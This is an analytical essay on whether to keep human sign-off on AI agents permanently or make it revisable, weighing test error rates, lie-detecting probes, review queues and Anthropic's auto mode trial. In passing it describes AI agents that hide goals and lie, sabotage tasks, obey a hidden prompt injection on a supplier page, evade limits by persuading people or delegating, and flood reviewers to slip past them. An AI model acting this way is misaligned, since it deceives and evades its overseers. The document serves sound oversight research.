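| Chance that an unsafe agent passes | Expected value of the revisable cap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 1% | 23 |
| 4.3% | About 0 |
| 6% | −12 |
| 10% | −40 |

The permanent cap is better once *f*, the share of unsafe agents that pass the test, exceeds 30/700, or about 4.3%. This threshold depends on how much harm an unsafe agent would do and how confident people were beforehand that the agent was safe. If the harm were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the permanent cap would be better unless the test passed no more than about one in 2,300 unsafe agents. But if people were already 90% confident that the agent was safe and the harm was still 1,000, even a test that passed 90% of unsafe agents would do as well as the permanent cap.

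A test's measured error rate is also likely to understate *f*. Bostrom points out that when an estimated risk is very small, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much greater than the risk itself. Suppose that a test appears to pass 1% of unsafe agents, but there is a 10% chance that the method is unsound and really passes half of them. The overall chance that an unsafe agent passes is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, which is above the threshold.

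The wilderness argument also assumes that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. This is only partly true for agents. Researchers can study a capped agent's internal workings, but they can't observe how it behaves without a reviewer until someone removes the reviewer. If removing the reviewer were the only way to learn, waiting would reveal nothing and the right to relax the cap later would be worthless. Small trials help only with actions that people can reverse, so researchers need other evidence about irreversible ones.

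### Evidence beyond a good record

Researchers have made the most progress by looking inside models. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a state, such as lying, from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contained a statement that the AI had reason to know was false. To check an agent, the researchers add a question after its action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no", and compare the probe's scores.

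One of their experiments closely resembles the problem that a clean record can't solve. Researchers trained a hidden goal into one of two models. Both models denied having the goal, so one of them was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, and nobody could have told the models apart by reading them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

A clean record leaves the odds of bad aims at 1 to 49, but passing this probe would lower them to about 1 to 790, because an honest model passes 97% of the time and a lying one 6%. Evidence about aims is therefore possible in principle, so supporters of a permanent cap can't rely only on the weakness of track records.

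But 6% is still above the 4.3% threshold. If we also count the honest models that the probe would wrongly block, the revisable cap in the example would be worth about −13, so the permanent cap would still be better. Requiring an agent to pass two such tests would raise the value to about 26 if the tests' errors were unrelated, but they probably aren't, because whatever gets a model past one probe may get it past another.

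The experiment was also easier than the real problem, because the researchers knew which goal to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements the model believes are false, so they can miss a statement that is true but misleading. Haralambiev (2026) finds in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes can also miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that lie detectors have trouble with sophisticated deception and models trained to evade them.

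Probes are improving quickly, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues got them to work on models with hidden goals, where another team had earlier found them ineffective. In simulated jobs where some agents secretly pursued a second task, the new probes distinguished sabotaging steps from honest ones slightly better than monitors that read the agent's actions. They also cost far less to run, which matters if automated checks are to replace some human ones.

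In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for this field that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. Detecting most problems would help greatly with everyday faults. But for the agent in the example, a test has to catch more than 95.7% of unsafe cases, and if the possible disaster is larger, it has to catch nearly all of them.

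A mathematical proof that an agent has good aims could in principle do better than any test, since a correct proof has no error rate. AI has made proofs much easier to produce. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But that theorem is a precise statement about whole numbers, and nobody has stated as precisely what it means for an agent to have good aims.

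Proofs about the software around an agent are more realistic. A developer might prove that a payment tool never sends more than $500 a day, whatever instructions the agent gives it. This could justify dropping sign-off for payments within that limit, even if nobody knows the agent's goals. The proof would not cover actions the agent takes by other means.

### Whether a revisable cap would hold

Supporters of a permanent cap can reply that people will relax a revisable cap for bad reasons. A company usually earns more when its agents can do more alone, and every review gives it another chance to argue for looser limits. Even a perfect test doesn't help if people ignore its result. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that commercial pressure leads people to free the agent whatever the test finds. After three years, the chance that they would have freed an unsafe agent is 5.9%, which is above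 the threshold.

Limits show some signs of erosion among ordinary users. Anthropic reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, people sometimes tune out the requests for approval. It responded with Plan Mode, which lets a user approve the agent's whole plan at the start and still intervene later. This may well be better supervision, but Anthropic introduced it because the prompts were a nuisance, not because new evidence showed the agent was safer. Still, a convenience feature in a coding tool is weak evidence that companies would drop a limit on catastrophic actions to make money.

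A permanent cap would face the same pressure, because a legislature can repeal a law it once called permanent. Suppose the permanent cap has a 0.5% chance of repeal each year, and repeal frees the agent without any test. Over ten years, the chance of repeal is about 4.9%, and the cap's expected value in the example falls from 0 to about −33. A revisable cap with a perfect test and a 2% yearly chance of giving way to the pressure is worth −98 over the same period. With a 0.5% yearly chance, it would be worth about −4.

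With these numbers, the revisable cap is better if its yearly chance of giving way is below about 0.9%, a little under twice the permanent cap's. The reply therefore depends on how much more often people give way when a rule can be revised. An openly revisable rule invites lobbying, but it also gives people with good evidence an alternative to campaigning for repeal.

The design of the review could make a large difference. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* bars an agent from judging the evidence about itself, and there is at least as much reason to apply that rule to the company selling the agent. Reviewers could also publish the standard of evidence before seeing any results, which would make it harder to lower the standard for a popular product.

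Inspection needs particular care because a company that must pass a probe to sell its agent has a reason to train the agent until it passes. The agent may then learn to pass without its aims improving. Private tests like those proposed for autonomy certificates would make this harder, but a company could still build similar probes and train against those.

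## The case for a short list of permanent limits

People could avoid much of this testing by permanently requiring human sign-off for a few of the gravest actions and letting agents do everything else without it. Supporters of this middle position accept the argument for a permanent limit, but only for those actions. They expect to avoid nearly all the losses from a broad cap, because most of those losses come from checking ordinary work.

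*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, comes close to this position. It suggests that some decisions, such as making a large, irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of a mistake. But it calls for balancing each limit against the usefulness it takes away, and leaves open whether some actions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need approval.

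A person who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can spend 2.4 minutes on each request if there are 1,000 of them, but four hours on each if there are ten. A short list may therefore protect people from the actions it names better than a broad cap does.

### Lists that already exist

The best-known item on any such list is the use of nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official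 Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point.

The United States and China gave up very little by agreeing to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports Sullivan saying that neither country was about to hand the decision to use them to AI. The statement sets no end date and no condition for lifting the limit, but it isn't a treaty, and either government could abandon it.

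The two presidents agreed on this while they still disagreed about export controls. On military AI in general, they said only that countries should consider the risks carefully and develop it prudently. They may have found it easier to be definite about one decision because neither side had to give up anything it was using.

Many companies have also defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions autonomously. In a survey that the consulting firm KPMG published in September 2026, 49% of organisations had done so. The respondents were 314 US business leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue (Dunham, 2026, *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?*). Banks seem to have moved earlier. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026* (2026) put the share among banking leaders at 67%, and described banks where a person validates an agent's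 outputs without overseeing each action.

In the September survey, 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least 13% were working on agents without having defined any such situation. The figures don't show how long the companies' lists are. Because a company can remove an item whenever it likes, these lists are revisable caps, even if nobody plans to revise them.

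### When review is worth its cost

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of how much an agent should do without review. It applies to many actions of one type, of which the agent takes a share *a* unreviewed. Reviewing an action costs *c*. An unreviewed action does an expected harm of *h*, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. An agent that misreads a supplier's web page, for example, may repeat the mistake in every order until someone notices. The average cost per action is:

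*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

The first part is the cost of review and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. As *a* rises, the cost changes at a rate of −*c* + *h* + 2*βha*. It is lowest where that rate is zero, so the best share to leave unreviewed is:

*a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*)

If *h* is 0.3*c* and *β* is 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of them. (The book describes the harm in this example as a third of the review cost, but that would give 0.67.) If *h* is 0.8*c*, the best share falls to 0.08. Once *h* exceeds *c*, the harm from leaving even one action unreviewed is greater than the cost of reviewing it, so people should review them all.

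Darapaneni and colleagues write that when harm is below the cost of review, some autonomy is worthwhile but full autonomy is not. Their equation doesn't quite support this. If *h* is less than *c*/(1 + 2*β*), it gives a share above 1, meaning that people should review nothing. With *β* at 1.5, the threshold is a quarter of the cost of review. The expected harm from much of an agent's routine work may well be below that threshold, and a short list of permanent limits would not restrict such work.

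The model is only a sketch. The paper acknowledges that nobody has estimated the model's parameters in a real deployment, and the model assumes that a reviewer catches every harmful action.

### How the cost grows with the list

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and each review costs $15. For 990 ordinary actions, *h* is 15 cents. For the other ten, it is $500. If *β* is 1.5 and errors spread only among actions of the same type, the model gives these weekly costs:

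| Actions that need sign-off | Review | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $12,871 | $12,871 |
| The 10 dangerous ones | $150 | $371 | $521 |
| Those 10 and 90 ordinary ones | $1,500 | $319 | $1,819 |
| Those 10 and 490 ordinary ones | $7,500 | $132 | $7,632 |
| All 1,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

Requiring sign-off on every action costs about 29 times as much as requiring it only for the ten dangerous ones. It is also worse than requiring no sign-off, because the company spends $15,000 to prevent $12,871 of harm. Nearly all the benefit comes from reviewing the ten dangerous actions, and adding any ordinary action to the list costs far more than the harm it prevents.

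The saving depends on knowing which ten actions are dangerous. If nobody could tell them from the rest, people would have to treat all 1,000 as one type with an average *h* of about $5.15. Their best option would be to review a random 36%, at a total cost of about $11,900 a week.

The share of actions a list covers can also understate how often it interrupts work. If one action in 100 needs sign-off and these actions occur at random, 87% of jobs with 200 actions will stop at least once. If the list covers only one action in 10,000, about 2% will. A list that applies only to a few kinds of job, such as payroll, would leave most other work uninterrupted.

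Making limits permanent also costs less when the list is short. If a company requires sign-off for only the ten dangerous actions, dropping that requirement would save it at most $150 a week, however good the evidence became. If it requires sign-off for all 1,000, it could save almost $14,500 a week just by cutting the list to those ten.

But a permanent list may not stay short. If people can add items but never remove them, each new scare could lengthen it. A list that covers 1% of an agent's actions and grows by 10% a year would cover all of them in about 48 years. Supporters of a short list need a rule that makes items hard to add, but that rule would also delay new limits when people discover a real danger.

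### Rare disasters and who pays for them

A very small chance of disaster can decide whether an action needs review. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 billion adds $10 to *h*. For an action that costs $15 to review and has an *h* of $4.50, the best unreviewed share was 78%. The extra $10 raises *h* to $14.50 and cuts that share to about 1%. If the possible loss exceeds $10.5 billion at the same odds, people should review every such action.

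A chance that small is hard to measure. Being 95% confident from an agent's record that the chance is below one in a billion would take about three billion actions without a disaster. Even that record would rule out only carelessness, not bad aims. If every action carried such a chance, the extra $10 would apply to ordinary work too, and most of that work would be worth reviewing under the model. The case for a short list therefore assumes that only a few kinds of action carry most of the tail risk.

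A company's own calculation will also leave out harm to people who had no part in deciding to use the agent, which Darapaneni and colleagues call the externality of action. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the same chance of disaster adds only $1 to its *h*. The company would do best to leave 58% of these actions unreviewed, while the best share for society is about 1%.

This is a reason to put such limits into law. The book's model allows for legal rules that fix *a* at zero for certain actions whatever the cost, such as European restrictions on automated decisions with legal effects on a person. When such a rule binds, its "shadow price" is the saving the organisation gives up, here about $2.70 per action.

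The paper predicts that organisations will lobby against this price. If the law covers ten such actions a week, the company loses about $27 and has little reason to lobby. If it covers 1,000, the loss is about $2,700. A short list may therefore last longer than a broad cap, because companies would gain less by repealing it. But a single item could still attract heavy lobbying if it blocked a very profitable product.

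### Objections from both sides

People who want limits to be revisable can object that a short list contains the gravest actions, and an agent may need to take one of them in an emergency that leaves no time to ask. The ten reviews in the example cost $7,800 a year. If waiting for a person caused a $10 million loss once a century, that would add an average of $100,000 a year, so even a short list can be expensive.

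Supporters of a broad cap worry instead that an agent can cause a catastrophe through many steps that all look harmless. Darapaneni and colleagues give a small-scale example. A manufacturer lets an agent order supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One supplier's catalogue page contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within the limit, but together they could waste about 333,000 rupees.

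The model handles such cases badly because it assigns harm to single actions. Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and would take 1,000 steps. The expected harm is $10, or one cent per step if spread evenly, so no step is worth reviewing under the formula. Yet a reviewer who stopped one essential step might prevent the whole disaster.

An agent can also get around a list by having someone else take the forbidden action. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send emails and uses one to persuade a person to do what the agent is forbidden to do. It could also pass the job to another agent. Darapaneni and colleagues would address this by never letting an agent pass on more authority than it received. They add that instructions can accidentally lose meaning as agents hand them on. If each handoff loses 3% of what the user intended, five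 handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%.

Limiting totals as well as single actions would answer part of this objection. If the manufacturer required sign-off once a month's orders from one supplier passed 200,000 rupees, a person would see the fifth full-sized order. This works when the steps add up in some obvious way, but a rented laboratory, a chemical purchase and a set of emailed instructions have no common total to limit.

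A second AI system could monitor the whole sequence instead. Shavit and colleagues suggest this, but warn that running the monitor on the same model as the agent might double the computing cost. Hidden text that misleads the agent might also mislead the monitor. Even so, for harm built from small steps, a short list with a monitor may protect people better than a broad cap without one, because a manager approving each of the forty orders separately would have seen only ordinary requests within the limit.

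## What human approval costs and what it catches

Every limit that requires sign-off depends on a person to read each request and refuse the dangerous ones. Several studies from 2026 measured how much attention this takes and how often it works. Most of them looked at programmers, whose agents leave detailed logs.

### Agents that wait for people

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic, which has rebuilt much of its work around agents. By August, agents that employees themselves started and directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, lists the study's data: employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, message patterns, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and 17 interviews with staff.

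The ratio depends on how the researchers counted. They left out any wait longer than 30 minutes and assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. If employees worked 60 hours, the ratio would be four to one. But 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that the count omits agents that run entirely on their own.

People can't answer this many agents promptly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. If sign-off caused all of that waiting, it made the work take five times as long.

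But sign-off probably causes only a small part of the waiting. An agent also waits for its next task or for an answer to a question. By early August, Anthropic had made an automated check the default for its staff's use of Claude Code, so employees no longer had to approve most commands (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If sign-off accounted for a tenth of the waiting, removing it would shorten sessions by 8%.

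A session left open overnight may also count as waiting. The wait doesn't matter if the agent had finished its work, but sometimes it could have carried on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. with the automated check switched on. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and left him three code changes to review. If it had needed his approval for a single command at 10.30, it could have sat idle for most of the night.

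The software engineer Lorin Hochstein makes a more basic objection to the 80% figure. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), he points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm in itself. The company loses something only if it could have used the result sooner.

Supervision also takes up employees' time. The share of their interactive Claude sessions spent on "meta-work", which means managing agents instead of doing the task itself, rose from 10% to 22%. Examples include writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and building dashboards to watch them. The percentages are approximate because the researchers used an automated classifier to sort a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and they cover much more than approval. Some meta-work reduces the need for people to respond. Hochstein,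 for example, mentions an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Under a cap, that agent could still put the requests in order, but it couldn't approve them.

Reviewers can't read everything that agents write. At 250 words a minute, an engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. Spending a 40-hour work week on nothing else would cover about 9% of it. Reviewers therefore have to judge most actions from a short request, which the agent may have written.

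### How a queue forms

A reviewer who takes an average of 30 seconds to decide on a request can handle 120 an hour. If each agent sends 40 requests an hour, three agents take up all of the reviewer's time.

Delays grow long even before requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, because requests tend to come in bunches. The standard formula for a single queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take longer to decide than others. If the reviewer can clear *μ* requests an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from request to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours.

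| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 45 seconds |
| 80 | 67% | 1.5 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

When requests rise from 80 an hour to 110, the load grows by 38% and the delay quadruples. To keep the delay at 1.5 minutes, the company has to pay the reviewer to be idle for a third of the day.

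The formula assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are still in the queue. If each agent instead waits for an answer, the queue can't grow without limit, but the agents sit idle. One reviewer can never support more than three agents' worth of work, so if a company runs ten agents per reviewer, they are idle at least 70% of the time.

Hiring more reviewers helps, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents, and 300 agents would need more than 100 reviewers. Sorting requests by urgency would help the urgent ones, if agents could tell which those were. One Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger.

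Reducing the number of requests makes a much larger difference. If each agent requests approval four times an hour instead of 40, one reviewer can serve 20 agents with the same 1.5-minute delay that two agents caused before. The remaining option is to review faster. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each request instead of 30 can clear twice as many, but will probably read them less carefully.

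### When review falls behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers did under this kind of pressure at a mid-sized software firm. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they shipped. The firm reached that target in the tenth month.

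By then, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so there were roughly twice as many changes per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewers checked about 84%, up from about 19%.

The share of changes that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, leaving less for the extra changes.

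Requiring a person to review every change would have meant about 47% more human reviews in April 2026 than staff did. The firm could have met this requirement by hiring reviewers, shipping less, or accepting even more silent approvals. More silent approvals would have formally satisfied the rule at almost no cost, but they would have provided very little protection.

Dropping human review from a third of the changes did no visible damage. Developers undid changes about as rarely as before, and follow-up fixes didn't become more common. Anthropic's workforce study found something similar. As PyTorchKR explains, colleagues deleted or undid agent-written code at the same rate as code that people wrote in the same month and part of the codebase.

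These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes but provide little evidence about rare disasters, because a measure based on thousands of routine changes would hardly change if one of them were catastrophic. AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would otherwise have caught. The study by He and colleagues covered a single firm, which they regard as an unusually favourable place to adopt AI.

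### A trial with one dangerous command

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. To find out how much reviewers catch, someone has to show them requests they should refuse.

Anthropic ran a trial before it changed Claude Code's default of asking the user to approve each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts and that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a fault in itself, but it gives users little reason to expect a dangerous command.

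Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. Claude can read files and edit its current project without any check. Most other actions go to a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The check receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to argue for approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

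For the trial, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

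The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of them stopped the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A company under a permanent cap can also use an automated check. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the 937 stopped by the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, an even lower share than they caught overall.

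The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### How far the trial generalises

Anthropic sells the product that did well, and chose the commands and the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. An engineer who might delete their own company's customer database would probably read more carefully, though perhaps not after dozens of prompts in one afternoon.

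A more serious limit for the debate over caps is that no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The vendor inserted an obviously dangerous command at an arbitrary moment. An agent with bad aims could disguise the command, explain it plausibly and wait until the reviewer was tired. Human reviewers would then do even worse, but the automated check might also fail. Because many users rely on the same check, an agent that found a gap in it could exploit that gap repeatedly, whereas human reviewers differ, so a trick that fooled one might not fool another.

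The check did less well in earlier tests. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the check with synthetic cases. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

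Data from real use are consistent with the trial. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. These are shares of flagged sessions, so serious harm must be much rarer across all use. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

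Some of the people who approved by hand may never have seen the harmful command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off. A cap would have to forbid such rules, and someone would have to enforce it on users who find it inconvenient.

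At businesses that adopted auto mode, people who used it shipped about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. If approval prompts caused the whole difference, the other users were producing a fifth less than they could have. The true figure may be smaller, because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, and keen users may have switched first. Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, but this doesn't measure what users gained from being interrupted less.

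If we cautiously assume that the prompts reduce output by only 5%, a company that already had the automated check would be giving up that 5% to raise the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. That is not worthwhile for ordinary coding. It might be for an action that could cause an irreversible disaster, depending on whether people review actions better when they know how much is at stake.

### Fewer and weightier requests

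There is some evidence that people pay attention when a request for approval is substantial and concerns something they care about. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of prompts about single actions. Most plan rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may want the work done another way, but the high rate suggests that users read the plans.

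In a cyber test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, a person also refused to approve the most serious unsanctioned action. But AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Experienced users already divide their work along these lines. At the software company Gusto, an engineer who normally uses auto mode goes back to checking each step by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro does the same before Claude sends comments to other teams, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says the automatic check does not replace that review. These users all keep something like the short list of permanent limits, but they chose the items themselves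 and can drop them at any time.

All this supports the idea that requiring approval for a short list of actions may protect people better than a broad cap, because reviewers can give each request more attention. Hiding a dangerous step in one of ten important plans, and measuring whether reviewers stop it more often than the testers stopped a dangerous command, would settle the point, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

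### Can more review make people less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to work out when extra review does harm. A guard program scores 125 actions that a coding agent might take and passes those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity, *C*. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the catch rate is 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65.

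If the guard passes on too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself. If it passes on too many, the tired reviewer lets them through. The safest arrangement lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
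| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and he didn't test it on people. He also labelled the 125 actions himself, and many are deliberately hard cases. When he had a language model label them in the roles of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. People who draw up a list of dangerous actions are likely to disagree in similar ways.

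Anthropic's trial provides a rough check on the idea. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests in a session, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% of those that come later. A reviewer who sees all 100 will stop 1.1 dangerous actions on average. If a filter sends the reviewer only 20 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer will stop about 1.4. The filter makes people safer as long as it catches at least 6.5 of the ten dangerous requests on average. So more review can do harm at realistic rates, but the difference is small compared with the number of dangerous actions that get through either way, which is at least eight on average.

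Fatigue matters more if someone exploits it. Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of the harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer has done 44 reviews by the time the malicious one arrives, and approves it about 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer has done 13 and still catches it. A malicious agent could flood its own reviewer in the same way, and requiring human approval for every action would make this easier. Limiting how many requests an agent may send per hour would be a partial defence, but it would also slow honest agents.

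### Designs that wear reviewers out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage lasts longer than one tiring session. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and think that the way people supervise agents in today's products makes them worse at it. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh had argued a year earlier against building fully autonomous agents, so they do not want people removed from the process.

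In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to step in. A programmer who used to write code all day and now approves an agent's code gradually loses the familiarity needed to spot a bad change, and a beginner who starts out approving an agent's work may never acquire it.

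Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions on them. But tired reviewers tend to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so this training can produce agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries, which make careful review even harder. This can happen even if no developer intends it and the agent has no hidden goal.

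It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and programmers' accounts, and it reports no new experiment. Anthropic's trial supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but it didn't follow anyone for months or years. Much of the research on lost skills concerns other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They respond that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

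The proposed remedies would make approval work better but take more staff time. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Companies could require breaks, move reviewers between tasks, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from the work going ahead. In Claude Code, the person who approves an action is usually the one who wants the task finished, so they have a reason to say yes. An independent reviewer doesn't have that incentive but needs longer to understand the request. If these measures raised the average review from 30 seconds to two minutes, a reviewer could clear only 30 requests an hour, fewer than a single agent sends in the queue example.

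Companies could also save reviewers' attention by having agents present each sensible unit of work all at once, and by having software check beforehand whatever needs no human judgement. They could plant known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's vendor did. A company that planted 100 dangerous requests and found that its staff stopped only 14 would know that its sign-off rule was mostly a formality. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, because they would sometimes see dangerous requests. To make a cap do more than produce signatures, a legislature could require companies to measure their catch rate this way and keep it above a minimum.

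The loss of skill is a particular problem under a permanent cap, because each new generation of reviewers has to learn the work. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% as agents took over the tasks that beginners used to do. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do their work without AI to maintain the knowledge that review requires. Under a permanent cap, companies would have to pay for that practice indefinitely, even when an agent could do the same work in a fraction of the time.

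## What a human gate costs scientific research

Human sign-off slows research more in fields where agents can do more of the work. In mathematics, agents can do most of the work of finding a proof, but in drug development most of the time is spent treating patients and waiting to see how they respond.

### Two projects of 100 days

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the whole can't become more than 1/(1 − *p*) times faster.

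Suppose two projects would each take 100 days without AI, and agents do their part of the work 20 times faster than people. Suppose also that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for sign-off, the same share of time that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend waiting.

| | Mathematics | Drug development |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' part, at human speed | 95 days | 10 days |
| Everything else | 5 days | 90 days |
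| Total with fast agents | 9.75 days | 90.5 days |
| Total if the agents also wait 80% of the time | 28.75 days | 92.5 days |

In the mathematics project, the agents do 4.75 days of work and people need another five days. If the agents spend four-fifths of their time waiting, their part takes 23.75 days, and the whole project takes about three times as long as it would without the waiting. In drug development, the same waiting adds two days to a three-month project, or about 2%.

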